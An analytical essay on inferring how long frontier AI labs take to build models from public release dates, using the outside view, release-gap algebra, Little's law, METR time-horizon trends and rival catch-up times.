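# Estimating how long hidden AI engineering takes from public model releases

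## What outsiders can see, and what the outside view is

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish little about how long the work takes. Their main products are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. When a company releases a new model, anyone can look up the release date, the price and a set of test scores, but not when the work began, how long each stage of training lasted or which attempts failed. Governments, investors, rival developers and safety researchers would like to know these durations because they could help predict when the next model will arrive. One way to estimate them is to look at how long comparable projects took, a method forecasters call the outside view.

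OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, a release gap of 49 days, according to the model list of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The release gap equals the time spent on GPT-5.5 only if OpenAI began the work on the day GPT-5.4 came out and released GPT-5.5 on the day the work ended. A large company with several teams has no reason to operate that way. The work could have taken far longer if a second team started in 2025, or less time if GPT-5.5 was GPT-5.4 with a few weeks of extra training.

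### How a company makes a model

Work on a model starts long before full-size training. Researchers test changes to the network's design, the mix of training text and the training software on small, inexpensive models, and keep the changes that still help as the models grow. They also use a series of small runs to predict how well a large one should do. Some of this research appears in papers, often late and without the commercially useful parts. Companies do not normally announce when a line of small trials became the plan for a particular product, and insiders might well disagree about the date. The start of the lead time, which runs from the first work to the finished model, is therefore unclear even to people with full access.

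The next step is pretraining, the first and usually the longest training stage. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months while the model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of pieces. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but does not dependably follow instructions. Outsiders often learn the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. If the developer lets people download the model, they also learn its size. They seldom learn when the run started and stopped, how often it crashed, or whether an earlier run was discarded.

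Post-training covers all the later training that turns a base model into a usable product. Developers show the model examples of good answers and train it towards the answers that people prefer. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program with a set of tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks that companies publish at release, typically describes this training in general terms. Companies often leave out which base model the new product grew from. This matters for timing because a company can post-train one base model several times and sell each result under a new version number, so the second of two releases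 may contain no new pretraining.

Cheaper versions often come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Customers see the models' names and prices. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano to 17 March 2026, twelve days after GPT-5.4 itself, whereas the three sizes of GPT-5.6 all appeared on 9 July. These gaps don't measure how long the small models took to make, because OpenAI could have finished them earlier and held them back. Outsiders also can't tell from the dates alone whether OpenAI used distillation or trained the models separately.

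Outsiders can see more of safety testing, because some of the testers work outside the company and publish their results. On 9 November, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with observations dated 23 September. A version fit for testing therefore existed at least 47 days before the summary came out. METR calls that version "Model 3 Early" in another report, which suggests that Anthropic kept working on the model afterwards. If so, testing and post-training overlapped, and adding up the lengths of the stages would overstate the total time.

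Outsiders still have little evidence to work from. For the previous version, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee. None of this establishes a start date. Deeper access does not necessarily help the public either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff saw much more internal material, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might speed up its competitors. Information about how fast the work goes is plausibly among what competitors most want.

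Before release, engineers also prepare the model for serving (running it for customers). They compress it, tune the software so each chip handles more requests, and set aside enough chips for expected demand. Outsiders can see the model's price and speed on release day, which hint at its size, but they can't see the weeks or months of preparation.

Companies also use models for real work before releasing them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it, and argue that the most advanced systems will exist there first. They expect companies to keep a growing number of systems internal permanently. On current practice, they quote the International AI Safety Report: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments." A count of public releases will miss any model that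 stays internal.

### Two measures of what a release can do

Release dates don't show how much each model improved on earlier ones, but two public measures help. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one number, on a scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer.

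GPT-5.4 scores 156.5 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, but their 90% intervals overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The index measures benchmark performance, not usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

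A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a collection, mostly software work, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

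The hours in a time horizon express difficulty, not the time the model spends on a task or the time its makers spent on the model. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because its collection held too few tasks that hard. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The new collection has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

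### The inside view and the outside view

An outsider, then, has dates and scores to work from. The idea of forecasting a project without knowing its plan comes from psychology. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report they published as a paper in 1979. Singular information concerns the case at hand, including its plan, people and foreseeable difficulties. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out. A forecaster who relies on singular information takes the inside view, while one who asks how long similar projects usually last takes the outside view. The set of similar cases is called the reference class.

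Most people rely on the inside view even when they have information about similar past projects, and they finish late. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking accounts for some of it, but they noted that the error often persists when people are penalized for underestimating. Part of their explanation is that many small risks add up to a large one. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds, and each of these problems is unlikely on its own. If a project faces ten independent risks of delay, each with a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a delay is more likely than not. Planners who sense this and add a margin usually add too little, because they stay too close to their first estimate.

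In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view. The usual illustration is an episode from Kahneman's own career, which he retells in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other such teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox already knew all this when, minutes earlier, he gave an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's.

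The team carried on and finished eight years later. Kahneman rightly calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast "surely a fluke", because one project cannot validate a method. Experiments provide better evidence. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students in their final semester when they would hand in their honours theses. The average best guess was 33.9 days, but the students took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times as long. That average leaves out four who had still not submitted two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the day they had predicted, and more than half missed even the date they gave for the case in which everything went as badly as it could.

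The same students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Knowing their own projects helped predict the order in which they would finish, but their estimates of how long the projects would take were wrong overall. An outsider to an AI company is in the opposite position, knowing hardly anything about the particular project but having some hope of estimating correctly how long such projects generally take.

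In a later experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students had to complete a short computer exercise. Some of them first worked out when they would finish if they ran as close to the deadline as they usually did, and described how that might happen. On average their predictions were then almost exactly right, whereas a control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. This preparation removed the optimistic bias, but the typical error was about the same size in both groups, 1.9 days against 1.8. Other students who predicted the control group's times were too pessimistic, expecting 8.5 days. The control group remembered finishing similar work about a day before the deadline, but this time they were quicker. A reference class can mislead when the new task differs from the old ones.

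Kahneman and Tversky's procedure combines the average of the reference class with what the forecaster knows about the particular case. The forecast starts at the average and moves towards the forecaster's estimate for that case, by a fraction that depends on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before. In their example, books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. If the editor's estimate is given a weight of 0.6, the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. For someone outside an AI company, the weight should generally be low, which keeps the forecast near the class average.

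### What the method needs

Past durations already include unplanned delays. This is their main attraction for outsiders, who could not list everything that might go wrong in a training run. For example, a METR time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. METR reports that in practice the process typically takes at least one to two weeks, including setup, because software breaks, tasks need repair and people must check suspicious results. Someone who had timed a few earlier evaluations could have guessed this without knowing the causes.

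The method requires comparable past cases and knowledge of how long they took. Kahneman and Tversky warned that comparable cases are hard to find for new products, whose histories look too different from one another. For costs, they suggested comparing the percentages by which projects exceeded their budgets instead of the amounts spent, because what makes a plan realistic or unrealistic is much the same across different projects. Comparing schedule overruns in the same way would require planned schedules, which AI companies rarely publish. A forecaster therefore has to settle for a class of past models, and broadening that class adds cases but makes them less similar to the new model.

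The second requirement is harder to meet. Fox knew roughly how long the other textbook teams had worked, and the coordinator of the thesis course recorded the day each thesis came in. Epoch AI's list has release dates for well over a hundred models but no start dates. A release date marks the end of a project or some point after it, so the gap between two releases is only a proxy for the project's duration, which nobody outside has measured. The list also has no counterpart to Fox's 40%, because it leaves out projects that companies abandoned. An average over released models therefore covers only the projects that worked.

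## What the gap between two releases measures

Suppose a company finishes a model on date C and releases it after a lag L. The release date is then C + L. For two models in a row, subtracting the earlier release date from the later one gives

release gap = (C₂ − C₁) + (L₂ − L₁)

The first bracket is the time between the two finishing dates, and the second is the change in the release lag. An outsider sees only their sum. For example, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out 49 days apart. If OpenAI held GPT-5.4 for 60 days before release and GPT-5.5 for 30, it finished the two models 79 days apart. If it held them for 30 and 60 days, it finished them 19 days apart. If it held them for 10 and 70 days, it finished GPT-5.5 first, by 11 days. These lags are invented, but known ones run from weeks to more than half a year, so differences this large are realistic.

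The lead time does not appear in the formula at all. To bring it in, write each finishing date as a starting date S plus a lead time T:

release gap = (S₂ − S₁) + (T₂ − T₁) + (L₂ − L₁)

Lead times affect the gap between two releases only through their difference. If every model takes the same amount of time and the lag never changes, the gap equals the time between the two starts, whether each model takes four months or twelve.

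The gap is a poor guide to difficulty for the same reason. A harder model has a longer lead time, which on its own would lengthen the gap, but managers who expect a project to be hard can start it earlier. If the second model needs eight months instead of four and the company begins it four months sooner, the gap stays the same.

An outsider can still put limits on the time between two models' finishing dates. If release lags always fall between one and five months, two lags differ by at most four months, so the time between finishing dates is within four months of the release gap. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the range is −2.4 to 5.6 months, which is too wide to be useful. The same margin gives a decent estimate for two models released three years apart, whose finishing dates would be 32 to 40 months apart.

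### Why long series are more reliable

The same uncertainty shrinks quickly when there are many releases in between. Number the releases from 0 to n and add up the n gaps. Each lag in the middle of the series lengthens the gap before it and shortens the gap after it by the same amount, so it drops out of the total. Only the first and last lags remain:

average release gap = (Cₙ − C₀)/n + (Lₙ − L₀)/n

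A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum. In the following made-up example, the company finishes a model exactly every three months, while its release lag varies between two and five months.

| Model | Finished (month) | Lag (months) | Released (month) | Gap since previous release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
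| 4 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 4 |
| 6 | 18 | 3 | 21 | 2 |

Someone who looked only at models 3 and 4 would conclude that the company makes a model every month, or every five months if they looked only at models 2 and 3. The average of all six gaps is 19/6, or about 3.2 months, and its error is (3 − 2)/6 months, or about five days.

The error falls faster than in ordinary averaging. If lags vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 months, a single gap has a typical error of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 months. Over twelve gaps the typical error of the average is 2.1/12, or roughly five days. Ordinary averaging of twelve independent errors would divide by √12 and leave about 18 days. (The time since the latest release is an unfinished gap and needs separate handling.)

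This cancellation depends on the lags having no long-term trend. If a company holds each model half a month longer than the one before, then Lₙ − L₀ equals n/2 months, and the average gap is half a month too long however many releases there are. This could happen if a company increasingly uses its models internally before selling them. A constant lag cancels out of every gap, so the estimated pace is correct, but the public record is still behind the company's real position. If a capability doubles every seven months and the lag is always three and a half months, the best internal model has about 1.4 times the capability of the best public one.

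### The argument over METR's trend line

The best-known trend built on release dates is METR's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and plotted it against each model's release date, which gave a doubling time of about seven months. In May 2025 Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, objected to using release dates as the horizontal axis. His example was o1 and o3, OpenAI's first two generations of reasoning models.

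METR estimated o1's time horizon at about 40 minutes and o3's at about an hour and a half, 2.25 times as long. It published the o3 result when OpenAI released the model in April 2025, but OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December. Ruthenis asked what would have happened if OpenAI had let METR test it then. He counted 98 days between the announcements of the two models. Seven months contain 2.14 such intervals, so horizons would have seemed to grow by a factor of 2.25^2.14, or 5.7, every seven months. By early May, forecasters would have expected a public model with a horizon of about 4.6 hours. None existed, so they would have concluded that progress was far behind schedule. The actual April result beat the trend, so they concluded that progress was ahead of schedule, and the only difference was when OpenAI let METR test the model.

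Another commenter replied that the time before release varies, but not by enough to matter much in practice. On this view, the trend is reliable only over several releases and cannot date anything to within six months. Two points can be misleading, and the commenter's solution is to use more.

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, also answered in *All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies*. He explained that the regression uses public release dates and agreed that testing or announcement dates would be more arbitrary. He added that each measurement is noisy, and that a pattern appears only because METR covered years of models and many orders of magnitude. A single model could easily be off by a couple of months or a factor of two if, for instance, the company changed its schedule, or the model happened to suit METR's tasks or worked badly with METR's software. A company barely at the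 frontier might also release a slightly better model just before the leader releases a much better one.

The size of the lag error supports Kwa here. Ruthenis's alternative history depends on a single gap between releases, where that error is largest. Moving one model by four months hardly changes a line fitted over six years.

Ruthenis's second, stronger objection was that the line might fit the old data too closely. The earlier models sat almost perfectly on it, but the first advance after METR published it was an outlier. He suggested dropping GPT-2 and GPT-3, which date from before ChatGPT changed the industry. The remaining models gave a doubling time of about 130 days, which put o3 roughly on trend, so he withdrew part of his criticism. Release lags cannot explain why the doubling time fell from seven months to a little over four. The two fits differ because they include different models,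 and adding more release dates does not settle which models belong to one trend.

### Overlapping projects

Large companies work on several models at once, so a release gap can be much shorter than a lead time. The relationship is known as Little's law, after John Little, who proved it in 1961. For any steady flow,

work in progress = release rate × lead time

A company that releases a model every two months, each after twelve months of work, has six models in progress at any time. If each model takes four months, the company can keep the same schedule with only two in progress. An outsider who sees only a new model every two months cannot tell whether each one took twelve months or four.

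OpenAI released models at roughly this pace in 2026, with an average gap of 63 days across GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. We could calculate the lead time by dividing the number of projects OpenAI had under way by its release rate, but companies don't publish how many projects they have under way.

The law implies that if a company always has at least one model in progress, its average lead time cannot be shorter than the average gap between its finished models. This is probably the safest inference from a steady series of releases, but it is weak, because the true lead time could be several times longer.

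Abandoned projects also take up people and chips. If a third of all projects never reach customers, a company that releases a model every two months must be releasing or abandoning 0.75 projects a month. If projects last twelve months on average, it has nine under way, rather than the six you would get by counting only released models. Little's law also applies to the wait before release. If the company releases a model every two months and each waits three months after it is finished, then on average 1.5 finished models are waiting inside the company.

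Lead time is ambiguous when products share a base model. Suppose a company spends six months on pretraining, then makes three products from that base model one after another, with two months of post-training each. If all three lead times are measured from the start of pretraining, they are eight, ten and twelve months, an average of ten. If the second and third products count only their own post-training, the lead times are eight, two and two months, an average of four.

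Little's law describes a steady flow, but AI companies have been growing and changing their methods. Suppose a company starts a model every three months and shortens its lead time from twelve months to six, by one month per model. The release gap drops to two months while the lead time is shrinking and returns to three once it stops. Outsiders might read the short gaps as a permanent pace and the return to three months as a slowdown, although the company still makes each model in half the original time. If a company instead doubles the number of models it starts, and each takes a year, the release record doesn't change for a year.

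### Did o3 take three months?

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 in a video, which Willison (2024) covered live in *Live blog*. The company skipped the name o2 because a telecoms firm owns the trademark. The LessWrong discussion *o3* (2024) opened by reporting that the model scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was far lower, and set new records on two programming tests.

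Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "progress from o1 to o3 was only three months." He took this as a sign of how fast progress would be with the new method, reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before an answer. He contrasted this with the older approach of scaling up pretraining, which he said produced a new model every one to two years.

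Ruthenis called the three-month figure likely false or misleading. Rumours of an OpenAI reasoning project, called Q* and later Strawberry, had circulated since the company's board crisis in November 2023, and by those accounts the system had already done well on new mathematics tests. So o1, or a capable prototype of it, had existed for more than a year when OpenAI announced o3. He thought OpenAI had only recently trained o3 and was showing it straight away. In the notation above, L₁ was long and L₂ was close to zero, so the gap between announcements was much shorter than the gap between finished models.

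Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked why one couldn't "just count from announcement to announcement". He granted that OpenAI had worked on the method before o1, but said a company is always working on the next thing. He asked whether o1 was OpenAI's best internal model of its type when the company announced it, and whether o3 was its best now. If the answer is the same both times, the lags between development and announcement are about equal and cancel. He allowed one exception. If o3 used a newer base model, some of the improvement came from earlier pretraining.

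Ruthenis answered that the two announcements came at different stages of development. OpenAI announced o1 when it had two versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, ready for customers. By then its engineers had made the models cheaper to run and set up the servers, which must have taken some time. At its highest setting, o3 cost thousands of dollars per task on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, so it was clearly not ready to sell. He conceded that the evidence for o3 being OpenAI's best internal model was weaker than the evidence that o1 had existed well before September.

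Ruthenis's case for a long preparation has some weaknesses. Another participant, LGS, doubted that OpenAI had spent months making GPT-4 cheaper before its release and attributed such delays mainly to post-training and safety testing. The cost of o3 also depended on how many attempts it made. With six attempts per task instead of 1,024, it cost about $20 per task and still scored far above o1. But Ruthenis needs only the weaker claim that OpenAI took o1 further towards a product before announcing it than it took o3, which is hard to dispute.

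Depending on which events count as the start and the end, the distance from o1 to o3 comes out very differently.

| Start | End | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Full o1 released, 5 December 2024 | o3 announced, 20 December 2024 | 15 days |
| o1-preview announced and released, 12 September 2024 | o3 announced | 99 days (3.3 months) |
| Full o1 released | o3 released, 16 April 2025 | 132 days (4.3 months) |
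| o1-preview released | o3 released | 216 days (7.1 months) |
| Rumoured prototype, November 2023 | o3 announced | about 13 months |
| Rumoured prototype | o3 released | about 17 months |

Nobody in the argument defended the figure of 15 days, which compares a finished product with a demonstration. The other figures differ by a factor of five, and Wei's conclusion depends on which one is used. Compared with a pace of one new model every one to two years, 99 days is about four to seven times faster, 216 days is about two to three times faster, and thirteen months is hardly any faster.

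The longest figures, though, largely measure o1's lead time. A prototype that did well on some mathematics tests in 2023 still needed development before OpenAI released o1-preview ten months later, so those months weren't all waiting. If the rumours were accurate, the first model of this kind took at least ten months to go from a working prototype to release. The interval between finishing o1 and finishing o3 could still have been much shorter.

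The gap formula gives a usable range for that interval. If OpenAI finished o3 just before announcing it, the interval is 3.3 months plus however long OpenAI held the finished o1-preview before releasing it. If it spent one to four months preparing that release, the interval is 4.3 to 7.3 months. The gap between the two public releases, 7.1 months, is near the top of this range. Three to seven months is a reasonable estimate for the step from o1 to o3, with Wei's figure at the low end.

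Even this estimate may not cover the development of a whole model, because o3 may use the same base model as o1. Nat McAleese of OpenAI described o3 as the result of scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1. Leaked prices from the ARC-AGI test in December 2024 also suggested that o3 cost $60 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), the price OpenAI then charged for o1. A participant in the discussion who collected this evidence put the chance of a shared base model at about 65%. If the two models do share one, the interval measures only a round of post-training and excludes pretraining. The end point is also uncertain, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April appears to be a different version from the one it demonstrated in December.

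### A cheap tenfold increase

The interval was short partly because reinforcement learning had started at a small scale. Epoch AI made this argument in *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), using a graph that OpenAI showed when it released o3. The graph plotted scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, against training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). The final o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1.

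OpenAI did not explain what kind of compute the graph covered. Epoch AI inferred that it covered only reinforcement learning. The earliest version of o1 on the graph used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%, which would be very unlikely if the compute figures included pretraining.

Annual growth rates show how unusual a tenfold step was. Tenfold growth in 216 days is 49-fold a year. Over 132 days, roughly the four months that Epoch AI counted from the full o1 to o3, it is about 580-fold a year, and over Wei's three months it would be nearly 5,000-fold. Total compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning is part of that total, so its compute could grow faster than the total only until it made up most of that compute.

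To judge how soon that would happen, Epoch AI looked at companies that had published more. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with scores close to o1's, used roughly 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for reinforcement learning. This cost about $1 million, or 20% as much as pretraining its base model. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations in total, about 170 times as many. If reinforcement learning started at R1's level and grew tenfold every 99 days, it would catch up with that total in about nine months, even with the total growing fourfold a year. Catching up would take about a year if the tenfold increases came every 132 days, and about two years if they came every 216 days. Growth in reinforcement learning would then have to slow towards fourfold a year.

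R1 is an uncertain stand-in for OpenAI's models. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored well with less than a six-thousandth of the compute R1 used for reinforcement learning, helped by training examples from other reasoning models, so scores are a poor guide to how much compute a company used. Epoch AI also noted that a shortage of suitable problems could stop the growth sooner, while better data and algorithms could keep models improving after it slowed. Still, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every company was spending little on reinforcement learning and that moving from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. A company can repeat a tenfold increase like that quickly when it needs only a few more chips, but at $100 million it has to find a billion dollars' worth of chips.

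At least one developer reached the limit quickly. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining.

### What the next releases showed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 113 days after o3. The gap was short again, but the improvement was smaller. *tdko's Shortform*, on LessWrong, lists METR's measured time horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Going by o3 and GPT-5 alone, the horizon was doubling every 197 days, close to METR's original seven months.

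Shorter comparisons gave widely varying results. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with a horizon of 54 minutes. The implied doubling time from that model to o3 was 66 days. It was 326 days from o3 to Grok 4 and 92 days from Grok 4 to GPT-5. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 it was 122 days, close to the 130 that Ruthenis had found by leaving out the oldest models.

GPT-5 persuaded some forecasters that progress was slower than they had feared. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt pushed back his expectations for automated AI research, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast. He dated models by public release, which put o3 in 2025. Dating them by announcement would have put o3 in 2024 and made progress in 2025 look even slower.

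In January 2026 Kwa wrote for METR that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, a faster pace of one doubling every three and a half months. He also warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at the faster pace, so uncertainty in the scores matters more than an error of a few months in the release lag.

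These later results can be used to compare ways of extrapolating. *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a LessWrong discussion from April 2025, included an estimate that horizons would reach 16 hours in another twelve months if they kept doubling every three and a half months, as they had over the previous year. The same calculation with other starting points gives different dates.

| Basis of the extrapolation | Doubling time | Expected date of a 16-hour horizon |
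|---|---|---|
| o1-preview to o3, counted by announcement | 85 days | October 2025 |
| Models of the year before April 2025 | 3.5 months | April 2026 |
| o3 to GPT-5, counted by release | 197 days | February 2027 |
| METR's original trend, from 2019 | 7 months | April 2027 |

The estimate based on one year of models was the closest, given that Opus 4.6 was at around 12 hours in February 2026 and METR was cautioning readers about results above 16 hours by May. Both extrapolations from a single gap were off by months, one too early and the other too late. The original trend covered the most releases and was least affected by uneven lags, but it gave the latest date because most of its models came from a period of slower growth.

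OpenAI released models more often, as Wei expected. Its gaps of 49 and 77 days in 2026 were shorter than the 99 days between o1-preview and o3 that he had remarked on. But if each of those releases had used ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, OpenAI would have increased it a hundredfold between March and July. The later releases must have been smaller steps, and the 99-day gap is a poor guide to how long a tenfold increase would take now.

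## How long rivals take to catch up

Once a company has shown that a new method works, its competitors know that copying it is worth the money. The catch-up time is how long it then takes until one of them has a comparable model. A rival that built a reasoning model in response to o1-preview must have begun after OpenAI released it on 12 September 2024. The catch-up time therefore starts on a public date that is directly connected to the rival's work, whereas a release gap does not.

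If D is the delay before the rival begins, T its lead time and L its release lag, then

catch-up time = D + T + L

The formula for catch-up time, unlike the one for a release gap, includes the rival's full lead time. If the rival started work only after the first model's release, its lead time cannot be longer than the catch-up time. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview, so if o1-preview prompted the work, it took at most 130 days. OpenAI's own release lag is not part of the catch-up time, because a rival reacts to the public release.

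D is the weak point. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. A company with such a head start has a negative D and looks faster than it was. The 130 days also cover only the new part of the work, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a base model it released in December 2024 and would have wanted anyway.

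### Nesov's two-year estimate

In September 2025, Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, used catch-up times to forecast when RLVR would mature. He was replying to Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), which argued that better training tasks would not lift progress above its trend. Nesov wanted to know how long a company takes to turn an idea into a frontier model "after it becomes a clearly worthwhile thing to do". His reference class was the chatbots that OpenAI's rivals had built before RLVR.

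Nesov wrote that arguably only Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in that period, taking 1.5 years to do so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google had not caught up after more than two years. Its first credible frontier chatbot was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by then Google was already using RLVR heavily. Nesov concluded that companies would need about two years to start doing RLVR well, which meant some time in 2026–2027.

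He gave no starting date, but he was probably counting from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about 1.5 years before the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The calculation below uses the release dates in Epoch AI's list.

| Rival | Model that caught up | Time since ChatGPT | Same time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 568 days (18.7 months) | 3 April 2026 |
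| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 846 days (27.8 months) | 6 January 2027 |

Nesov's round figure of two years falls in September 2026, a little past the middle of this window.

Both rows depend on a judgement about when the company caught up. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, scored 126.8 on the ECI, against 122.1 for the mid-2023 version of GPT-4. If that counts as catching up, the catch-up time is 15 months and the window opens in December 2025. In Nesov's account, Google's chatbots without RLVR never caught up, so 846 days is a minimum. ECI scores could support a shorter time for Google. An updated Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.2 in September 2024, above GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would mean a catch-up time of 22 months, but OpenAI had released o1-preview, which scored 134.6, twelve days earlier.

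Two companies are also a very small reference class. The calculation leaves out rivals that never caught up, so the typical company looks faster than it was.

### Did companies do RLVR well in 2026?

If "done well" means that rivals matched OpenAI, they did so before the window began, and the forecast based on the chatbot analogy was much too late. Nesov himself counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as a frontier model with plenty of RLVR, and Google released it 6.4 months after o1-preview. In November 2025, on Epoch AI's later list, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5.

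Nesov presumably meant something more, since he already placed Google at the frontier and still expected the process to take about two years. He mentioned the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language, which a computer cannot simply mark right or wrong. He took the results as a lower bound on what was possible in principle, far above anything in practical use. He thought improvements in 2026–2027 might bring that ability into use, even without the larger computers of 2026.

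Events in 2026 fit this reading fairly well. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, four days after the window opened. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on the ECI, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing first place. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) called higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the top score rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year, compared with the usual 14.

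Readers could justify other dates equally well. Cloutier and colleagues say that most experts date the era of reliable AI agents from Claude Opus 4.5, which came only 14 months after o1-preview. By a stricter standard, no company has built a reliable agent yet, since no model in Hong's office tests did well enough to replace an employee.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the improvement came from RLVR, because companies had more compute in 2026 and probably trained larger base models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, several times as many as most earlier models. Outsiders therefore cannot use public evidence to test Nesov's suggestion that the gains might not need 2026 compute.

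His forecast covered two calendar years and set no threshold, so it could hardly have failed. He might have made it testable by predicting how long after o1-preview the best models from three companies would first score within two ECI points of each other. They had done so by February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, GPT-5.3 Codex 155.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 155.3.

### First replication and parity

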